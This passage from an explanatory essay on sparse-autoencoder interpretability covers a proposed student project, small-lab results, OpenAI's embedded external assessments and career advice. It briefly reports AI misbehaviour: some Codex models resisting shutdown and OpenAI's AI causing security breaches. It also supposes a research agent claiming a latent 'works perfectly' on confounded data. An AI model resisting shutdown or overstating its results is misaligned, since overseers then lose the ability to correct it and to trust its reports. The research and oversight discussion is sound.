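A small project can start from two results described earlier: the living-room latent that failed in French, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent that worked in several languages. A student could find out which case is more typical by testing a random sample of latents:

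1. Choose a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Draw 40 latents at random from those whose labels on Neuronpedia describe something concrete, such as a place or an object.
2. Ask a language model to write 100 English sentences for each latent, 50 that mention the thing and 50 similar ones that don't, and to translate them all into French, German and Japanese. Ask people who read those languages to check a sample.
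3. Run the 16,000 sentences through Gemma and record each latent's highest value on each of its own sentences. Calculate the AUROC separately for each language.
4. Train a linear probe for each concept on half of the English sentences. Compare it with the latent on the other half and on their translations.

The language model has 2.6 billion parameters, which take about 5.2 GB at two bytes each. The SAE has about 75 million weights and adds 0.3 GB. Together they fit on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. At 25 tokens a sentence, the data come to 400,000 tokens, which a GPU like that can process in well under an hour.

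Most of the processor time would go to mistakes and repeated runs. Twenty hours at an assumed 50 cents an hour would cost $10. Writing, translating and checking the sentences with a commercial language model might cost another $10. The largest requirement is about five days of the student's time.

The probe helps explain a failure. Suppose the typical latent scores 0.95 in English and 0.65 in French, while the typical probe scores 0.95 and 0.90. The activations would then contain information about the concept that carries over to French but that the latent doesn't capture. The student could look for another latent that fires on the French sentences. Finding one would suggest that the SAE has split one concept by language. If the probe's score also drops in French, the model itself may represent the concept differently in French, or the translations may be bad. The first explanation is quite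 possible, because Gemma 2 learned mostly from English text.

Testing one SAE at one layer isn't enough to answer the question for SAEs in general. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with more latents and SAEs at other layers, and repeating the test on them would take little more than the extra processor time. Training SAEs of comparable size instead would take hours for each one, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues.

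### Results from outside the large laboratories

The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the best example of what a small group can do. Three of its authors gave Gmail addresses, and the affiliations listed were EleutherAI, an open research group; MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, a safety organisation.

They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For the experiment with Bob and Vanessa, they trained SAEs on about 7 million activations from Pythia-410M, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations take up about 14 GB, which fits on a laptop. Bricken and colleagues trained on more than a thousand times as many activations.

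The researchers swapped in latent values from the Vanessa sentence one after another, in an order that an algorithm chose, and measured how close the predictions came to those for Vanessa. Changing a few latents moved the predictions further than changing the same number of principal components, while altering the activation less. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately, so even changing all the latents left the predictions further from the target.

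They also followed single latents from input to output. One was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. Two others responded to apostrophes in different settings, such as "they'll" and "don't". The researchers also worked backwards from a latent that predicted a closing bracket to find the earlier latents that activated it.

The authors printed the labels and interpretability scores of the first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The scores ranged from 0.57, for a latent that responds to the number 5 and weakly to some names, to −0.11, for one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object". A reader learns more about typical latents from these five than from the apostrophe example. The authors also published their code so others could repeat the work.

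The transcoder research by Dunefsky and Chlenski also began outside the large companies, and MATS lists the paper among its fellows' work. The researchers trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The method separates connections that are the same for every input from those that depend on the input. Anthropic extended the transcoder design the following year, when it traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

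Small projects can also produce useful failures. A team in SPAR, a part-time research programme, reimplemented a new algorithm for finding circuits of SAE latents and tried to explain fully how GPT-2 small produced particular outputs. The attempt failed, and the team blamed the approximations that ordinary SAEs make. This was one attempt on one model, but it was a more direct test of whether the method can fully explain a model's outputs than another table of reconstruction errors would have been.

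At a still smaller scale, one person trained a 600,000-parameter model that predicted legal moves in six-by-six Othello with 99.3 percent accuracy. They then traced the model's circuits from its weights and a set of dictionaries, without running it on large amounts of data. Anyone can repeat work at this size, but a mechanism in a board-game model may have no counterpart in a language model.

The researchers in all these projects chose questions a small model could answer. Cunningham and colleagues could use a small model to test whether sparse directions locate a behaviour more precisely than principal components, but they couldn't use it to find out whether the same method would work on GPT-4.

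### What still needs a laboratory

The most obvious obstacle is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models. Without the weights, an outsider can ask Claude a question but can't record an activation or remove a latent. Even Google DeepMind's researchers could only guess why some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown.

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware, even when its weights are public. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes each, so it needs 25 processors with 80 GB of memory just to hold it. Recording its activations requires more memory, plus storage for the results. Researchers can share some of this hardware. For example, the interpretability library nnsight lets them run experiments on large open models hosted elsewhere, including one with 405 billion parameters. But a researcher who depends on a shared service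 can study only the models it offers.

Large training runs are a separate difficulty. An outsider can train an SAE for one layer of a small model overnight, but not a suite the size of Gemma Scope, let alone a dictionary with a billion latents. Experiments on the causes of a behaviour may also require repeating part of the language model's training with different data.

Open training data can help here. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models' training data, code and weights, described how Goodfire had used them to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the benefits of the training. Nobody could do this with only a model's weights.

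Outsiders also can't see how a commercial model behaves with its users or within its developer's own systems. The failures that matter most may occur on long tasks that no public dataset includes. A company can search its records for such cases and examine the model's activations on them, while an outsider usually has to invent the cases.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had begun working with four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from within. OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, their access may include saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI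 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

According to the passage on Goodfire that Mowshowitz quotes, the company's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and examine its models with Goodfire's software. They will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. The findings are mostly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

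This lets people from a small company study things that no public model can provide. For example, they could compare activations between successive stages of a frontier training run and tell the engineers about an unwanted change before training finishes. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's role is closer to an outside inspection. It has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove conclusions merely because they are unfavourable.

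The access has limits. Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that conversations help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

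Talking with engineers is especially important for interpretability researchers. A researcher who sees a group of latents change overnight needs to know whether the engineers changed the data, the reward or the code that evening. With only the activations, the researcher may spend a week trying to explain a change caused by a software update.

Goodfire isn't a typical outsider either. It has Anthropic's backing, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their own AI had caused security breaches. An independent student with a good idea about training runs doesn't have comparable access to the labs.

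### Advice and worries about careers

Neel Nanda, who supervises newcomers through MATS as well as working at Google DeepMind, encourages people to start research early. He thinks mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because the experiments give quick answers and need little compute. In his view, many academically minded beginners spend months reading papers when they should be writing code. His plan for someone who already knows Python and the basics of machine learning is:

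- **Up to a month on the basics.** Learn linear algebra well, program a small transformer and practise the main techniques. These include linear probes, swapping activations between two runs of a model, and using an SAE. Nanda doesn't think beginners need to train one.
- **Two to four weeks of tiny projects.** Spend one to five days on each, and choose safe questions, such as an extension of a published result. The aim is to get faster at running and interpreting experiments.
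- **Longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks.** Review each sprint when it ends and move to another question unless it went very well.

One of his exercises, for example, takes an afternoon. The student asks a language model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 small and subtracts the average sad activation from the average happy one. Adding the result to the activations while GPT-2 writes should make its text happier, and another language model can score how happy the text is. This difference-in-means method beat SAEs on AxBench.

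Nanda also advises people to treat every result as false, especially an exciting one, until they have tried hard to disprove it. He thinks good public work is the best credential a newcomer can have. He recommends writing directly to possible mentors, and choosing those likely to have time over the most famous.

In an online comment, Planas, a recent graduate with a decent amount of programming experience, was less confident. Planas wanted to start on easy open problems straight away but worried that the field was too small and too research-focused to lead to other technical jobs. In Planas's experience, most entry-level jobs and fellowships asked for engineering experience that new graduates rarely have. Planas asked whether people should do heavy engineering work first, and whether they would still have other options if interpretability made no progress.

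Both could be right. Nanda mainly argues that a beginner can do useful research, and the evidence from small projects supports this. Planas was asking whether someone can make a living from it. Employers in the notices above prefer engineers, which gives Planas's worry some support. But Planas had only personal impressions, Nanda has mostly seen people who had already found a mentor, and neither has figures on how many newcomers find work.

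Some people who did good public work later got jobs in the field. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the 2023 paper, co-wrote Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper two years later. So did Callum McDougall, who wrote a popular set of interpretability tutorials and later worked on Gemma Scope 2. But these examples leave out the people who did good public work and didn't get a job.

Planas worries about lacking practical engineering skills, which is also a risk in a career built from very short projects. Writing a notebook that runs once for its author teaches little about building something other people can rely on. The translation project could be better preparation if the student turned it into a tool that tests any Gemma Scope latent in any language, with automatic checks and instructions a stranger can follow. That would take longer than a week, but it would be useful to other researchers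 and give an employer outside interpretability something to judge. This is a career judgement, not an experimental finding.

### What AI agents change

Engineering experience may matter less if an AI agent can write and run the code. The best recent evidence concerns AI research in general. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in the models' programming skill did not decide the result.

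Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it needed about $43 worth of experiments to get as far as the best expert got with $100. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate was steady, the best model at the start of the period was only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

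Nanda regards choosing what to do next as one of the slower skills to learn, and expected newcomers to pick it up over months of practice. A newcomer can now ask a model to propose the next experiment, and may get better suggestions than a mentor would give. But a newcomer who always accepts them will get little practice noticing when they are wrong.

Choosing good experiments doesn't guarantee good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, and the study came out in July, three months before *TasteVal*, which is a long time at the current pace. The human researchers may also have had strong views about how to answer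 their own questions, but they knew the subject well enough to notice problems that an automatic score could miss.

The two studies suggest that agents have already taken over much of the programming and are getting much better at planning experiments, but people still have to decide whether the finished research supports its claims. Interpretability research needs this check because automated tools can misread a neuron, as one did with the Titanic neuron.

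Agents also make good controls easier to run. A researcher with one graphics processor can ask an agent to repeat an experiment with a random SAE, a linear probe, a second seed and new prompts. These checks used to take days of extra programming. Some of the most useful papers on SAEs consist largely of such checks, which required patience and a willingness to be disappointed more than access to a frontier model.

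An agent could probably write all the code for the translation project on the first day, but the student would still need to read the sentences it generates. The agent could write 50 sentences about living rooms that all end in a full stop and 50 others that all end in a question mark, then report that the latent works perfectly, even though punctuation alone would separate the two sets. Google DeepMind's researchers had almost the same flaw in their data on harmful requests.
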